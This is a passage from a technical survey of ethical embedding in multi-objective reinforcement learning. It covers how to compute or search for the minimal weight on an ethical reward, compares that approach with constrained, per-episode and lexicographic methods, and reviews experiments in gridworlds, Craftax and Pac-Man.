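Memory can limit CHVI before running time does. Ordinary value iteration stores one number per state, while CHVI in its published form stores up to n vectors of two numbers for every state and action. With a million states, six actions and 1,000 vectors per set, CHVI stores 12 billion numbers, or 96 gigabytes at eight bytes each, compared with 8 megabytes for ordinary value iteration. Keeping only one hull per state and recomputing the sets for the actions reduces CHVI's memory use to 16 gigabytes.

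### How many vectors a hull can have

Barrett and Narayanan give |A|^|S| as the worst case, in which every deterministic policy is optimal for some weight. With two rewards, only the weight w varies, and mathematicians have studied how often the best solution to a problem can change as one number varies.

Suppose first that the environment is deterministic. A policy then traces a single path from the starting state, and the cost of each step depends linearly on w. Finding the best path for every w is the *parametric shortest path problem*. According to *A Survey of Exact and Approximation Algorithms for Linear-Parametric Optimization Problems* (2025), Carstensen proved that the number of different best paths in a graph with N nodes can reach N^Ω(log N), or N raised to a power that grows at least in proportion to log N. An upper bound attributed to Gusfield, N^(log N + O(1)), is not much larger.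 The number of best paths can therefore grow faster than any polynomial in N, but it stays far below the number of policies. For 100 nodes, Gusfield's bound is about 2 × 10¹³ with logarithms to base 2 and without the constant, while six actions in 100 states allow about 10⁷⁷ policies.

*Parametric Shortest Paths in Planar Graphs* (2018), by Gajjar and Radhakrishnan, extends the lower bound to graphs that can be drawn without any lines crossing, such as a grid map with one walker. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) adapts the construction to MDPs, where the curve of best trade-offs between two objectives can have N^Ω(log N) corners.

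The hull can have even more corners when transitions are random. An MDP with a weighted reward can be written as a linear program, which maximises a linear function under linear constraints. *Two-phase algorithms for the parametric shortest path problem* (2010) cites Murty's result that the optimal solution of a linear program can change exponentially many times as one parameter varies. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* notes that the number of corners can be exponential in the number of states of an MDP with several rewards.

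A small example shows that two rewards are enough for this. The environment has levels, with two states Fₖ and Gₖ at level k, and the discount factor is 0.8. The episode ends at level 0, with a reward of (0, 1) in F₀ and (1, 0) in G₀. In every higher Fₖ, the agent gets no reward and chooses to go to Fₖ₋₁ or Gₖ₋₁. In every higher Gₖ, it gets an individual reward of 0.2ᵏ and moves to either of the same two states with equal probability.

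F₀ is worth w and G₀ is worth 1, so an agent in F₁ changes its choice once, at w = 1. From F₂, the optimal behaviour changes at w = 0.5 and 1.5, and from F₃ at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. Each further level doubles the number of changes. The difference in value between Fₖ and Gₖ is 0.4 times the absolute difference one level down, minus 0.2ᵏ. The absolute value turns each zero crossing into a V that touches zero at its lowest point. The subtraction moves that point below zero, so the graph now crosses zero twice, once on each side of the V.

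The hull at F₃ has five vectors: (0.512, 0), (0.48, 0.128), (0.384, 0.256), (0.224, 0.384) and (0, 0.512). The hull at F₂₁, in an environment with only 43 states, has 2²⁰ + 1 vectors, just over a million. Its neighbouring vectors differ by less than a hundred-millionth in ethical value, so a program that merged near-duplicates would keep only a few of them. The construction shows that there is no general guarantee that n stays small, but it doesn't show that a realistic environment would produce such a hull.

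### The sizes that researchers have found

The hulls in the literature are very small. The hull has three vectors in the Public Civility Game and six in Barrett and Narayanan's resource game, which has three rewards. Van Moffaert, Brys and Nowé (2014), in *Efficient Weight Space Search in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, used a submarine game on a grid of 10 by 11 cells. Its hull has ten vectors, one for each treasure, because they raised the values of most treasures to put every one on the hull. The hull of their version of the resource game has four vectors.

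n tends to be small because ethical rewards come from few events. In a deterministic environment without discounting, if an agent can trigger at most m events worth +1 or −1, its ethical total is a whole number between −m and m. Since no two vectors on a hull have the same ethical value, the hull then has at most 2m + 1 vectors, however many states the environment has. Discounting and randomness allow more ethical values, but many of the corresponding vectors are not on the hull.

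The number of rewards has a larger effect. In 2023, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues timed their method for several moral values on artificially generated environments. It handled up to seven objectives and almost a million states in less than five hours, but the time grew exponentially with the number of values.

### Starting from the ethical end

Only two vectors on the hull determine w_min, V* and its neighbour, and both lie at the ethical end. A designer can find them with a standard solver for MDPs with one reward:

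```
find V* by solving for Re, then for R0 among the best actions
w ← 0
repeat:
    solve the MDP with reward R0 + w·Re from the starting state
    (V0, Ve) ← value vector of the policy found
    if V0 + w·Ve is no higher than V0* + w·Ve*:
        return w
    w ← (V0 − V0*) / (Ve* − Ve)
```

The first line solves the lexicographic problem with two runs of ordinary value iteration, the second using only the actions that keep the ethical value at its maximum. Each pass through the loop finds the best policy at the current weight, and moves to the weight at which V* ties with that policy's value.

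In the Public Civility Game with rewards of ±10, the loop runs three times:

| Weight | Best policy | Its score | Score of using the bin | Next weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Throw | 4.67 | 0.59 | 4.08 / 12.40 = 0.33 |
| 0.33 | Wait and push aside | 2.27 | 1.38 | 1.68 / 2.40 = 0.70 |
| 0.70 | Wait and bin tie | 2.27 | 2.27 | stop |

To prove that the loop always ends with w_min, suppose that some policy beats V* at the current weight w. Its ethical value must be lower than Ve*, because V* has the highest individual value among the ethical policies. Rearranging V0 + w·Ve > V0* + w·Ve* then gives

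(V0 − V0*) / (Ve* − Ve) > w

The left-hand side is the next weight, so the weight rises every time. Every new weight is one of the ratios in the formula for w_min, and there are finitely many ratios because there are finitely many deterministic policies, so the loop must stop. When it stops, no policy beats V*, so no ratio exceeds the current weight. That weight is itself a ratio, or 0, so it equals w_min.

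The loop is a case of Dinkelbach's method, a standard technique for maximising a ratio, and it usually needs few rounds. Call the amount by which the winner outscores V* its *lead*, and the ethical value by which it falls below V* its *shortfall*. Two facts limit how fast both can persist:

- The old winner's lead shrinks to zero at the new weight, so it equalled its shortfall times the increase in the weight.
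- At the old weight, the new winner's lead was its present lead plus its shortfall times the same increase. It can't have exceeded the old winner's lead.

Dividing by the old winner's lead gives

new lead / old lead + new shortfall / old shortfall ≤ 1

The product of lead and shortfall therefore falls to a quarter or less in every round. In the Public Civility Game, the lead drops from 4.08 to 0.89 and the shortfall from 12.40 to 2.40. The product starts at about 51. If the loop ran for 20 more rounds, the product would be below 10⁻¹⁰, so at least one of the two would be below 0.00001.

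This bound doesn't depend on the size of the hull. In the construction with levels, the loop starting from F₃ tries the weights 0, 1, 1.5 and 1.75 and stops. Each step halves the number of hull vectors between the winner and V*. Starting from F₂₁, where the hull has more than a million vectors, the loop therefore needs 22 weights.

The loop saves little computation when the hull is small. In the Public Civility Game, it takes three rounds plus two runs for V*, or about five runs of ordinary value iteration, and CHVI with three vectors also takes about five times as much computation as ordinary value iteration. The loop does need much less memory, since it never stores a set of vectors, and it works with any program that can solve an MDP with one reward.

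The loop as written finds the threshold for one starting state. To cover every state, a designer can take the largest ratio over all states in each round and stop when no state has a policy that beats V*.

### Midpoints instead of crossings

Van Moffaert and colleagues had already replaced CHVI with repeated single-reward problems, because they thought operations on hulls took a lot of computation, especially with more than two rewards. Their algorithm uses Q-learning to train one agent at each end of the range of weights. If the two agents earn different value vectors, it trains another at the midpoint, and it keeps splitting every interval whose ends give different value vectors. In their illustration with two rewards, four levels of splitting show that the behaviour changes at a weight between 0.25 and 0.375.

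Splitting finds a boundary only approximately, and Van Moffaert and colleagues acknowledge that it could keep refining one forever. The crossing method finds the boundary exactly because it also uses the policies' value vectors. But Van Moffaert and colleagues wanted the whole hull, and splitting extends easily to more rewards. With three rewards each split needs five new weights, and with four it needs 19.

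### The weight as a price

The ethical weight also has a meaning in linear programming. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that an agent takes action a in state s. These numbers satisfy linear equations, since the agent can leave a state only as often as it enters or starts in it. The individual and ethical values are both weighted sums of them. The ethical-optimal policies therefore solve a linear program:

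maximise V0, subject to Ve ≥ Ve*

Suppose the designer drops the constraint and instead penalises the agent by w for each unit of ethical value below Ve*. The agent then maximises V0 − w·(Ve* − Ve), which is the scalarised value minus the constant w·Ve*. It can always get V0* by acting ethically, and it can get more exactly when w is below w_min. In optimisation, a penalty that makes the constraint unnecessary in this way is called an *optimal multiplier*. Every w from w_min upwards is therefore an optimal multiplier, and w_min is the smallest.

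A multiplier also measures how much individual value the agent gives up per unit of ethical value the constraint requires. If the designer of the Public Civility Game required an ethical value of only 2.30 instead of 2.40, the agent could wait and push the garbage aside in one episode out of 24. It would gain 1.68 / 24 = 0.07 in individual value and lose 0.1 in ethical value, a gain of 0.7 per unit of ethical value lost. If the designer required more than 2.40, no policy would qualify, so the optimal multipliers have no upper bound.

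### Can a constrained MDP express the ordering?

Solving a *constrained MDP* means finding the policy with the highest total of one reward among those that keep other totals within fixed limits. AI safety researchers often use this approach, with limits on damage or risk. In their 2022 article, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues did not use it because it "cannot express an ordering between objectives" like theirs.

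The linear program above is a constrained MDP, and its solutions have the value vector V*. If every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, a policy maximizes the average ethical value only if it maximizes the ethical value in every state. Constrained MDPs can therefore express the same ordering if the limit is exactly Ve*.

The remark is correct about limits that a designer sets without knowing Ve*. In the Public Civility Game, an agent could meet a limit of 1.2 by using the bin in only half of its episodes, and no policy could meet a limit of 3. The designer has to solve the ethical problem first and use its optimal value as the limit. Only the praiseworthy part needs this computation. For norms, the designer can set the limit on the penalty total to 0 in advance, because an ethical policy in the 2022 article incurs no penalties.

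Many proofs that a learning algorithm solves constrained MDPs assume that some policy satisfies the constraints with room to spare. These proofs do not apply when the limit is set at Ve*, because no policy can exceed it.

### Checking one action at a time

If the designer knows the model and wants a threshold for every state, an even shorter calculation is possible. A policy in an MDP is optimal if and only if no single action, taken once before returning to the policy, would improve its value. Let Q0(s, a) and Qe(s, a) be the individual and ethical values of taking action a in state s and following the ethical-optimal policy from then on. This policy is optimal for R0 + w·Re if, for all s and a,

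Q0(s, a) + w·Qe(s, a) ≤ V0*(s) + w·Ve*(s)

Solving for w gives

w_min = the maximum of (Q0(s, a) − V0*(s)) / (Ve*(s) − Qe(s, a)) over all s and a with Qe(s, a) < Ve*(s), or 0 if no ratio is positive

In the example with the states t1, t2 and s, there is one alternative to the ethical-optimal action in each state:

| State | V* | Alternative action | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| t1 | (1, 2) | (4, 0) | 3 / 2 = 1.5 |
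| t2 | (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 / 1 = 3 |
| s | (−0.75, 0.75) | (0.5, 0.1) | 1.25 / 0.65 = 1.9 |

The largest ratio is 3, the same threshold that CHVI gives. With 100 states and six actions, the designer would compute at most 500 ratios after solving for V*, even if the hull had a million vectors.

This works because neighbouring corners of the hull almost always belong to policies that differ in one state, as Li and colleagues prove. Checking changes to the ethical-optimal policy in a single state is therefore enough to find its neighbour. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a similar property for agents whose score is the long-run average per step. The possible values of x(s, a) form a convex polytope in that setting too, and policies at adjacent corners differ in one state.

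The short calculation covers every state, so it can give a larger weight than a particular agent needs. For an agent that starts at s and could take the detour to t3, it gives 9 instead of 3. The designer can't correct this by leaving out the states that the ethical-optimal policy never visits, because an action in a visited state may lead to one of them and be worth more than the value calculated from Q0 and Qe. The crossing method, started from s, tries the weights 0, 2 and 3 and stops at 3, the right threshold.

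A designer who has a model and wants only the weight therefore doesn't need CHVI. CHVI also gives the intermediate behaviours and the weights at which they appear, which can help a designer who hasn't yet decided how ethical the agent should be.

### Finding a weight by training

All of these methods go through the states one by one. That is impossible in the Ethical Gathering Game, which has more than 10⁶⁴ states. In this game, five agents collect apples on a grid to survive and can donate some to a common box. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) replaces planning with training for this game.

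They first train a *reference policy*, which behaves as the designer wants and replaces the ethical-optimal policy. Their algorithm extends a lexicographic version of proximal policy optimisation, a common way of training neural networks to act, to several agents. It improves the ethical reward first, then improves the individual reward as far as it can without lowering the ethical one.

The *Ethical Weight Finder* then looks for the weight by binary search. It starts with an interval from 0, which is too small, to a value the designer believes is large enough. To test the midpoint, it trains the agents from scratch on the scalarised reward and adds up their ethical returns. If the sum is within a tolerance of the reference policy's sum, the midpoint becomes the new upper end, and otherwise it becomes the new lower end. The search stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen precision,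 and it takes the upper end as the weight.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues searched the interval [0, 10] with a precision of 0.2 and a tolerance of 4.0 for two versions of the game. Six halvings shrink the interval's width to 10 / 2⁶ ≈ 0.156, which is below the precision, so each version took six training runs plus one for the reference policy. If two of the five agents are efficient gatherers, the search tests 5, 2.5, 1.25, 1.875, 2.1875 and 2.34375. Only the first two pass, so the weight is 2.5. If four are efficient, the weight is 1.71875.

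They report 80 million training steps for the reference policy and an average of 70 million for each run of the search. Their stated total of 420 million is exactly six times 70 million, so it apparently omits the reference policy. Including it brings the total to 500 million steps to find one weight. The crossing method finds the weight for the Public Civility Game by solving a few small MDPs.

### What the approximate method gives up

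The theorem for finite MDPs guarantees that a sufficient weight exists. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues assume that one exists, because their agents see only part of the environment and learn alongside one another. The theorem also guarantees that every optimal policy is ethical when the weight is above w_min. With several agents, the counterpart of an optimal policy is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no agent gains by changing only its own behaviour. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues' definition of an ethical environment requires at least one equilibrium to be ethical, so the agents could still settle on an unethical one.

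Binary search also assumes that if one weight passes, every larger weight passes too. This is true for a single agent that acts optimally, because its ethical value never falls as the weight rises. With several equilibria and imperfect training, a large weight can fail by chance. If the run at 5 had failed, the search would have continued between 5 and 10 and could not have returned 2.5. The search also never tests its upper end, so if all six runs had failed, it would have returned 10 whether or not 10 was enough.

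The result also depends on the tolerance. The reference policy's ethical returns add up to about 40 in the version with two efficient agents and about 29 in the other, so a tolerance of 4.0 accepts behaviour that falls short by up to 10% or 14%. Even without training errors, the same settings would give the wrong weight for the Public Civility Game with rewards of ±10. Waiting is the best behaviour for weights between 0.24 and 0.7, and it would pass the test because its ethical shortfall is only 2.40. The search would accept 0.3125, where waiting scores 2.27, throwing 1.55 and using the bin 1.34. It would then reject 0.15625, where throwing is best, and return 0.3125, where the agent leaves the garbage lying about. With a tolerance of 1.0, it would return 0.78125, which is sufficient. The tolerance therefore has to be smaller than the smallest ethical difference that matters but larger than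 the random variation between training runs, and in some environments no value meets both conditions.

Because the test uses the absolute difference, it also rejects agents whose ethical returns exceed those of the reference policy by more than the tolerance. An exact reference policy has the highest possible ethical value, but a trained one may not.

### Methods for the whole front

Li and colleagues also break the search for all good trade-offs into simpler problems. They solve a single-reward MDP once to find one corner of the Pareto front. They then evaluate all policies that differ from that corner's policy in one state, move to the neighbouring corners, and repeat the evaluation at each. The number of rounds equals the number of corners, which can be huge. A designer looking for w_min could start at V* and stop after one round, which amounts to the one-action test above.

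The paper contrasts its approach with Optimistic Linear Support, which repeatedly solves a weighted problem in the direction with the largest possible improvement to the current set of policies. The crossing method is similar, but it ignores every improvement that doesn't involve V*.

The 2026 work on model checking solves weighted problems to find one good trade-off under hard constraints. Each solution gives an achievable policy and an upper bound on all policies, and the program picks the next weights to close the gap between them. Requiring an ethical value of Ve* as a hard constraint would express the ethical ordering. However, the result is correct only within a chosen error and may be a random mixture of policies.

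*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) divides up the search without using weights. Its algorithm, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation, encloses all possible trade-offs in a box. In each round, a solver looks for a policy that beats a given point on every reward. If it finds one, the algorithm discards everything that policy dominates. If it doesn't, the algorithm discards everything better than the point. At every stage, this gives a bound on how far an undiscovered trade-off can be from the ones already found.

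The number of rounds depends on the precision, not on the number of policies. If each reward ranges over 10 units and the tolerance is 0.1, the algorithm needs at most 100² − 99² = 199 rounds for two rewards and 100³ − 99³ = 29,701 for three. It can also find policies off the convex hull, which no weight can produce, such as the slower version of waiting in the Public Civility Game. Finding them doesn't help compute w_min, because they never determine the threshold.

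## What the weight guarantees to an agent that learns

All the methods above produce a number. What the designer wants is a well-behaved agent, and a sufficient weight is one of five premises that together lead there:

1. The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the designer has a correct model of it.
2. The ethical reward scores behaviour as the designer intends.
3. At least one ethical policy exists.
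4. The weight is greater than w_min.
5. The agent's learning algorithm ends with an optimal policy for R0 + w·Re.

The embedding theorem shows that, given finiteness and the existence of an ethical policy, a sufficient weight exists and every optimal policy at such a weight is ethical-optimal. The algorithm needs the model to find the weight. The second and fifth premises are not part of the theorem, so a designer has to assume them separately to conclude that the agent will behave well.

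The researchers prove that a policy that maximises the ethical reward obeys all the norms and is as praiseworthy as possible, according to the norms and grades that the designer wrote down. Nobody can prove that the designer wrote down the right ones. The definition of an ethical policy is also all-or-nothing, and Rodríguez Soto himself asks why a policy that earns 95% of the possible ethical reward should not count as ethical. He answers that the designer should leave optional good acts out of the reward. In the Public Civility Game, this would mean dropping the bonus for putting the garbage in the bin. The threshold would fall to 0.24, and the agent would wait and push the garbage aside. The answer is consistent, but it removes any incentive to do more than duty requires, and providing that incentive was the reason for having a praise reward.

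The fifth premise holds for some simple algorithms. Q-learning keeps a table with one value estimate per state and action, and after each step it moves the relevant estimate towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. In a finite MDP it converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. Rodríguez Soto restricts his guarantee to tabular algorithms like this one, because no algorithm that uses deep neural networks has been proven to reach an optimum. Even if the designer computes the weight exactly, an agent that learns with a neural network may not learn the ethical policy.

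To converge, a Q-learning agent also has to make mistakes, such as throwing garbage at R repeatedly to learn how much reward this loses. The guarantee applies to the policy at the end of training and does not limit the harm done before then. The lack of a limit is acceptable in a simulator but much less so on a real pavement.

### Why train an agent at all?

A designer who has computed w_min already has an ethical policy. Each vector that CHVI returns belongs to a policy, and the policy behind V* is the one the agent is supposed to learn. The methods that need less computation also find V*, as their first step. The problem is clearest in the Ethical Gathering Game, where Mayoral-Macau and colleagues trained a reference policy for 80 million steps until it behaved as they wanted, then used several times as many steps to find a weight. This raises the question of why the designer should train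 an agent instead of installing the policy directly.

Rodríguez Soto replies that the designer may control the environment but not the agent. Changing the agent's algorithm works only if its owner agrees to take the ethical reward into account, and it leaves the agent with a harder, multi-objective learning problem. A city can't reprogram the delivery robots of ten companies, but it can fine them, and it can use w_min to work out how large the fines have to be.

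*Policy teaching* starts from the same position. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022), a designer alters an agent's reward so that it adopts a policy from an admissible set, which typically consists of the policies that use only permitted actions in each state. The designer tries to keep the new reward close to the old one while having the agent do well on the original task. An optimal solution exists whenever the admissible set is not empty. The circularity objection doesn't arise here, since the agent belongs to somebody else from the start. Ethical embedding is a more restricted version in which the designer adjusts one number. That makes the result easy to compute and explain, but the designer can't increase the penalty for one tempting offence without changing the others.

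The reply is convincing if the fine reduces a quantity that the agent already maximises, and if the designer knows enough about the agent to set the fine. The second condition is harder to meet for agents that belong to other people, because the designer knows least about them, but an upper limit on the value of their goal can be enough. In the Public Civility Game with rewards of ±10, the threshold for the weight is 0.1 + 0.03g, where g is the value of the goal. This gives 0.7 for g = 20 and 1.3 for g = 40. A city that knew only that no company valued an arrival at more than 40 could set the weight to 1.4 and cover every company, provided that they all shared the discount factor of 0.7.

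The reply doesn't fit the published tests, because in both the Public Civility Game and the chatbot study, the researchers wrote the learning agent themselves and could have installed the policy.

The chatbot study suggests another reason to train the agent. The weight came from transition probabilities estimated over 500 simulated games, but the chatbot then learned in the game itself. A policy has to specify the right action in every state, while the weight only has to exceed one ratio, so a weight with a large margin could tolerate modelling errors that would spoil a copied policy. No theorem covers this case, because the guarantee applies to the environment the designer modelled, and the chatbot's margin was only 1.5%.

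### How far ahead the ethical policy is

An optimal policy wins by some distance, and for an agent that learns imperfectly the distance matters. Let G be the individual value that a rival policy gains over the ethical-optimal one, and L the ethical value that it loses. The ethical-optimal policy's lead is w·L − G. Dividing G by L gives the rival's own threshold t, so

lead = (w − t)·L

For the second-best vector, t is w_min, so the lead is the margin times the gap in ethical value. Waiting is second best here. At a weight of 0.71, the bin leads waiting by 0.024 and throwing by (0.71 − 0.33) × 12.40, or about 4.7, so the agent will learn not to hit anybody long before it learns to use the bin.

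Discounting makes the lead smaller at the moment of choice. An agent at the bin is ahead by 0.1 on the fifth step, when the bonus arrives. At the start, four steps earlier, this lead is worth 0.7⁴ × 0.1 = 0.024.

A Q-learning agent in a deterministic game can learn its values almost exactly, so a lead of 0.024 is enough for it. An agent that estimates values from noisy experience may rank the two routes wrongly unless each estimate is within 0.012 of the true value. If returns vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 1, the agent needs about 7,000 runs of each route to bring the standard error of each average down to 0.012. At a weight of 1.4, twice the threshold, the lead is 1.68, and two runs of each route bring the standard error below half of that.

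Some algorithms always choose actions at random, with probabilities that favour higher values. The odds of choosing one action over another are e^(lead/T), where the lead is the difference between their values and T is a setting called the temperature. With T = 0.1 and a lead of 0.024, the odds are 1.27 to 1, and the agent uses the bin 56% of the time. With a lead of 1.68, the odds are about 20 million to 1.

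The formula also shows what remains of the guarantee if the learner gets close to the optimum without reaching it. No policy has a threshold above w_min, so a policy with an ethical shortfall of L trails the best total by at least (w − w_min)·L. If the agent's total is within δ of the best, then

L ≤ δ / (w − w_min)

A learner's error usually grows with the size of the rewards, so suppose the agent gets within 5% of the best possible total. The table shows how often such an agent could wait instead of using the bin.

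| Weight | Best total | 5% of the total | Episodes in which the agent could wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.29 | 0.11 | all |
| 1.4 | 3.95 | 0.20 | 12% |
| 7 | 17.39 | 0.87 | 6% |
| 70 | 168.59 | 8.43 | 5% |

Most of the improvement comes from raising the weight to twice the threshold. Beyond ten times the threshold there is almost no further improvement, and the agent begins to do worse at its task. At a weight of 70, an agent that used the bin and then never walked to its goal would lose 3.92 in individual value, which is well within the tolerance of 8.43. At a weight of 7, even one wasted step, a loss of 1.18, exceeds the tolerance at that weight. The minimal ethical weight, w_min, is therefore most useful as a unit of measurement. For this game, an imperfect learner would do best with a weight between about two and ten times w_min.

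### Averages and single episodes

All of these values are expectations over many runs. When the agent hits someone with garbage, that person suffers in a particular run, so it matters whether individual runs can go badly even when the average is good.

If the agent can always keep the norms, an ethical policy incurs no expected penalty and never breaks them, apart from events of probability zero. This is because penalties are never positive, so they can average 0 only if the penalty is 0 in almost every run. The guarantee weakens if the learned policy falls short of an ethical one. For example, if the penalty for hitting R on the first step is −10, an average penalty of −0.01 means one person hit per thousand episodes.

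If some violations are unavoidable, the average does not show how they are distributed. Suppose a robot has to cross a crowded hall. On one route it bumps into exactly one person every time. On another it bumps into nobody nine times out of ten and into nine people the tenth time. The second route averages 0.9 collisions instead of 1, so it has the higher ethical value and is optimal under every weight above the threshold. A designer who found nine collisions in one crossing intolerable could not fix this by changing the weight.

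Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested how much this matters in practice. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources and fights or avoids creatures, and defined three dilemmas:

- In *No Killing*, harmless creatures are easy food, but killing one is a violation. Farming is the ethical alternative.
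- In *Sustainability*, each unit of wood beyond eight per episode is a violation.
- In *Proportional Force*, killing a hostile creature from more than five tiles away is a violation.

Each violation subtracts 10 points from the ethical reward, and there is no praise. The experiments compare four ways of training. The first subtracts the penalties directly from the game score, and in some versions also ends the episode after one or several violations. The second multiplies the penalties by a weight, with five settings from 0.1 to 10. The third adjusts the weight automatically until the average number of violations meets a budget, which makes the weight a multiplier in the sense of the previous section. The fourth applies a budget within each episode, counting the game score in full until the agent exceeds the budget and giving it almost no weight afterward.

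That last rule depends on what has already happened in the episode, so the agent also observes its running totals. At each step it receives the change in the rule's value, and without discounting these changes add up to the rule's value for the whole episode. Each setting had three training runs of a billion steps. The researchers then counted every violation in about 2,400 episodes per setting.

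An agent trained on the score alone earned 37.1 points and killed a harmless creature in 95% of *No Killing* episodes. Judged by average score against average violations, the four methods were indistinguishable. Differences appeared when Singh and colleagues compared agents with similar scores episode by episode:

| Training in *No Killing* | Score | Episodes with a kill | Episodes with more than one | Average kills in the worst tenth |
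|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of 1 in each episode | 34.2 | 56% | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Average budget of 0.5 | 34.3 | 48% | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 76% | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with a per-episode budget killed in more than half of its episodes, but almost never more than once in an episode. To check whether the extra information about running totals explained this, the researchers also gave it to agents trained with a fixed weight, and their worst episodes did not improve. In *Sustainability*, the agent with a per-episode budget had more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the agent with an average budget, although one of the training runs there collapsed. *Proportional Force* was uninformative because even the unconstrained agent almost never attacked from a distance.

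These results are evidence against linear weights in general, but weaker evidence against a weight above w_min. The researchers estimate that a kill is worth about 2.5 points to the agent. A weight of 0.1 subtracts only 1 point for it, so the agent still gains by killing. That weight is therefore below the threshold, and an ethical embedding would never have chosen it. The largest weights in the sweep and the per-episode method with a budget of zero both brought violations close to zero at a score of about 31. This follows from the argument about averages, since a distribution with no violations has no bad tail. The per-episode method is better when the designer tolerates some violations or can't avoid them.

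A designer can also combine the two approaches. Once the state includes the running totals, a per-episode rule becomes an ordinary reward on a larger MDP. The designer could penalize the second collision in the hall ten times as heavily as the first and compute w_min on the larger model, which would have many more states.

### Keeping the rewards separate

A designer who controls the agent can also keep the rewards separate and change how the agent chooses. A good reason to consider this is that a single reward that depends only on the current step can't express most multi-objective tasks, as *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows. Ethical embedding avoids this problem because it only needs the right policy to score highest, and the other policies can fall in any order. At a weight of 0.71, for example, waiting scores 2.27, while using the bin and then never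 reaching the goal scores −1.63. The lexicographic order ranks the second policy above the first because it has the higher ethical value.

A lexicographic learner keeps one table of estimates for each reward. In each state, it takes the action with the highest ethical estimate and breaks ties by the highest individual estimate. It needs no weight, no model and no knowledge of the reward scales. Increasing the individual reward for reaching a goal would not lead it to act unethically, as it could with an agent that uses a fixed weight.

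The method also needs a margin, because two estimates learned from experience are almost never exactly equal. The learner has to treat nearly equal estimates as ties, or the individual reward would never count. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that such learners converge to a lexicographically optimal policy, provided the tolerance for ties stays above zero and ends up smaller than the smallest gap between the values of two actions. In the civility game, using the bin one step late lowers the ethical value from 2.40 to 1.68. A learner with a tolerance of 1 would treat the delay as harmless, so the tolerance has to be below 0.72.

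That gap is much wider than 0.024, but a weighted learner can have a wide gap too. At a weight of 1.7, the margin is 1 and the bin's lead over waiting is 2.40, the full difference in ethical value. The lexicographic learner's advantage is that it doesn't require computing the minimal weight of 0.7 first.

*Thresholded* methods relax the priority. The agent has to reach a set level of ethical value, and all values above that level count as equal. Choosing the level is difficult. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) explains that designers need some prior idea of the range of values for each thresholded reward, and that one way to get it is to run a weighted-sum method first. For norms alone, the level is known in advance to be 0.

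Levels below 0 cause a deeper problem. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the Bellman equation fails under this ordering, so thresholded Q-learning lacks the guarantees of Q-learning. For example, suppose that rewards are not discounted and an agent may break one norm per episode. It can break a norm for 10 points at one choice and for 1 point at a later one. At the later choice, breaking the norm and keeping it both meet the threshold of −1, so the agent breaks it for the extra point. It then learns that a violation at the first choice would bring the total to −2, so it keeps the norm there. It ends up with 1 point, although it could have earned 10 with the same number of violations. To do better, it would have to remember at the later choice whether it had already broken a norm, as the agents in Craftax do.

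### Both methods on the same task

In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Emery Neufeld compares a linear weight with a thresholded learner on a miniature Pac-Man game with a 5-by-3 grid and one ghost. After eating a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghost for 200 points. A list of norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent and specified that eating a ghost counts as eating a person. At every step, a theorem prover checked the chosen action against the norms, and the agent received an ethical penalty if the action was forbidden. The threshold was 0, which the penalty total can never exceed, so the threshold has no effect and the rule becomes strictly lexicographic. The problem with the Bellman equation therefore doesn't arise, and Neufeld proves that the thresholded learner's choices are ethical-optimal if an ethical policy exists.

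After 9,000 training games, the two agents had converged to the same policy. Both won 82.0% of 1,000 test games and ate 0.142 ghosts per game. Ordinary Q-learning won 68.5% and ate 0.851 ghosts per game. When Neufeld added a norm that permitted eating the ghost, both agents' results exactly matched those of ordinary Q-learning.

But neither had learned to behave perfectly. When the theorem prover also blocked forbidden actions during the test games, the same agents ate one ghost in 1,000 games and won slightly more often. Most of the violations were therefore avoidable, and the failure was in the premise that the learner reaches an optimum.

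The methods performed differently in a larger maze with two ghosts, where a table of estimates was impractically large. Neufeld replaced it with a weighted sum of a few features, such as the number of ghosts nearby. The lexicographic agent stayed where it started, since it could not break a norm there. The weighted agent won 91.9% of its games and ate 0.034 ghosts per game, compared with 1.67 for an agent that ignored the norms.

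Approximation error is one possible explanation. If the estimates make every move look slightly riskier than standing still, and the learner does not treat nearly equal values as ties, it will stand still however many points it could earn by moving. The best practical argument for a weight is that it lets points outweigh a tiny ethical difference, which makes the agent more tolerant of small errors.

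Strict priority may also require the paralysis. Suppose that leaving the charging station is worth 100 to a robot and carries a one-in-a-million risk of a penalty of 1 that staying avoids. The ethical-optimal policy is then to stay, and w_min is 100 million. Both lexicographic learning and a weight above w_min would keep the robot at the station. A designer who wants the robot to do its task has to accept some exchange rate between the task and the risk, and a weight below w_min makes that rate explicit.

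Where a norm allows no exceptions, blocking forbidden actions protects more reliably than either kind of learner. For the robot on the bridge, Dargasz proposes a filter that prevents it from pushing people off and training that teaches it to rescue those in the water. Neufeld's results suggest that the filter works best on an agent that has also learned from penalties. When the filter was added to ordinary Q-learning in the small game, it eliminated ghost-eating but cut the win rate from 68.5% to 46.6%, because the agent had never learned to plan around the forbidden move.

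## Tests in gridworlds

The method guarantees that an agent will be ethical if it reaches an optimal policy and its environment is modelled correctly. Experiments are therefore informative only when one of these conditions is in doubt. Between 2021 and 2025, researchers tested the method in five settings, and the conditions became less certain as the settings grew larger.

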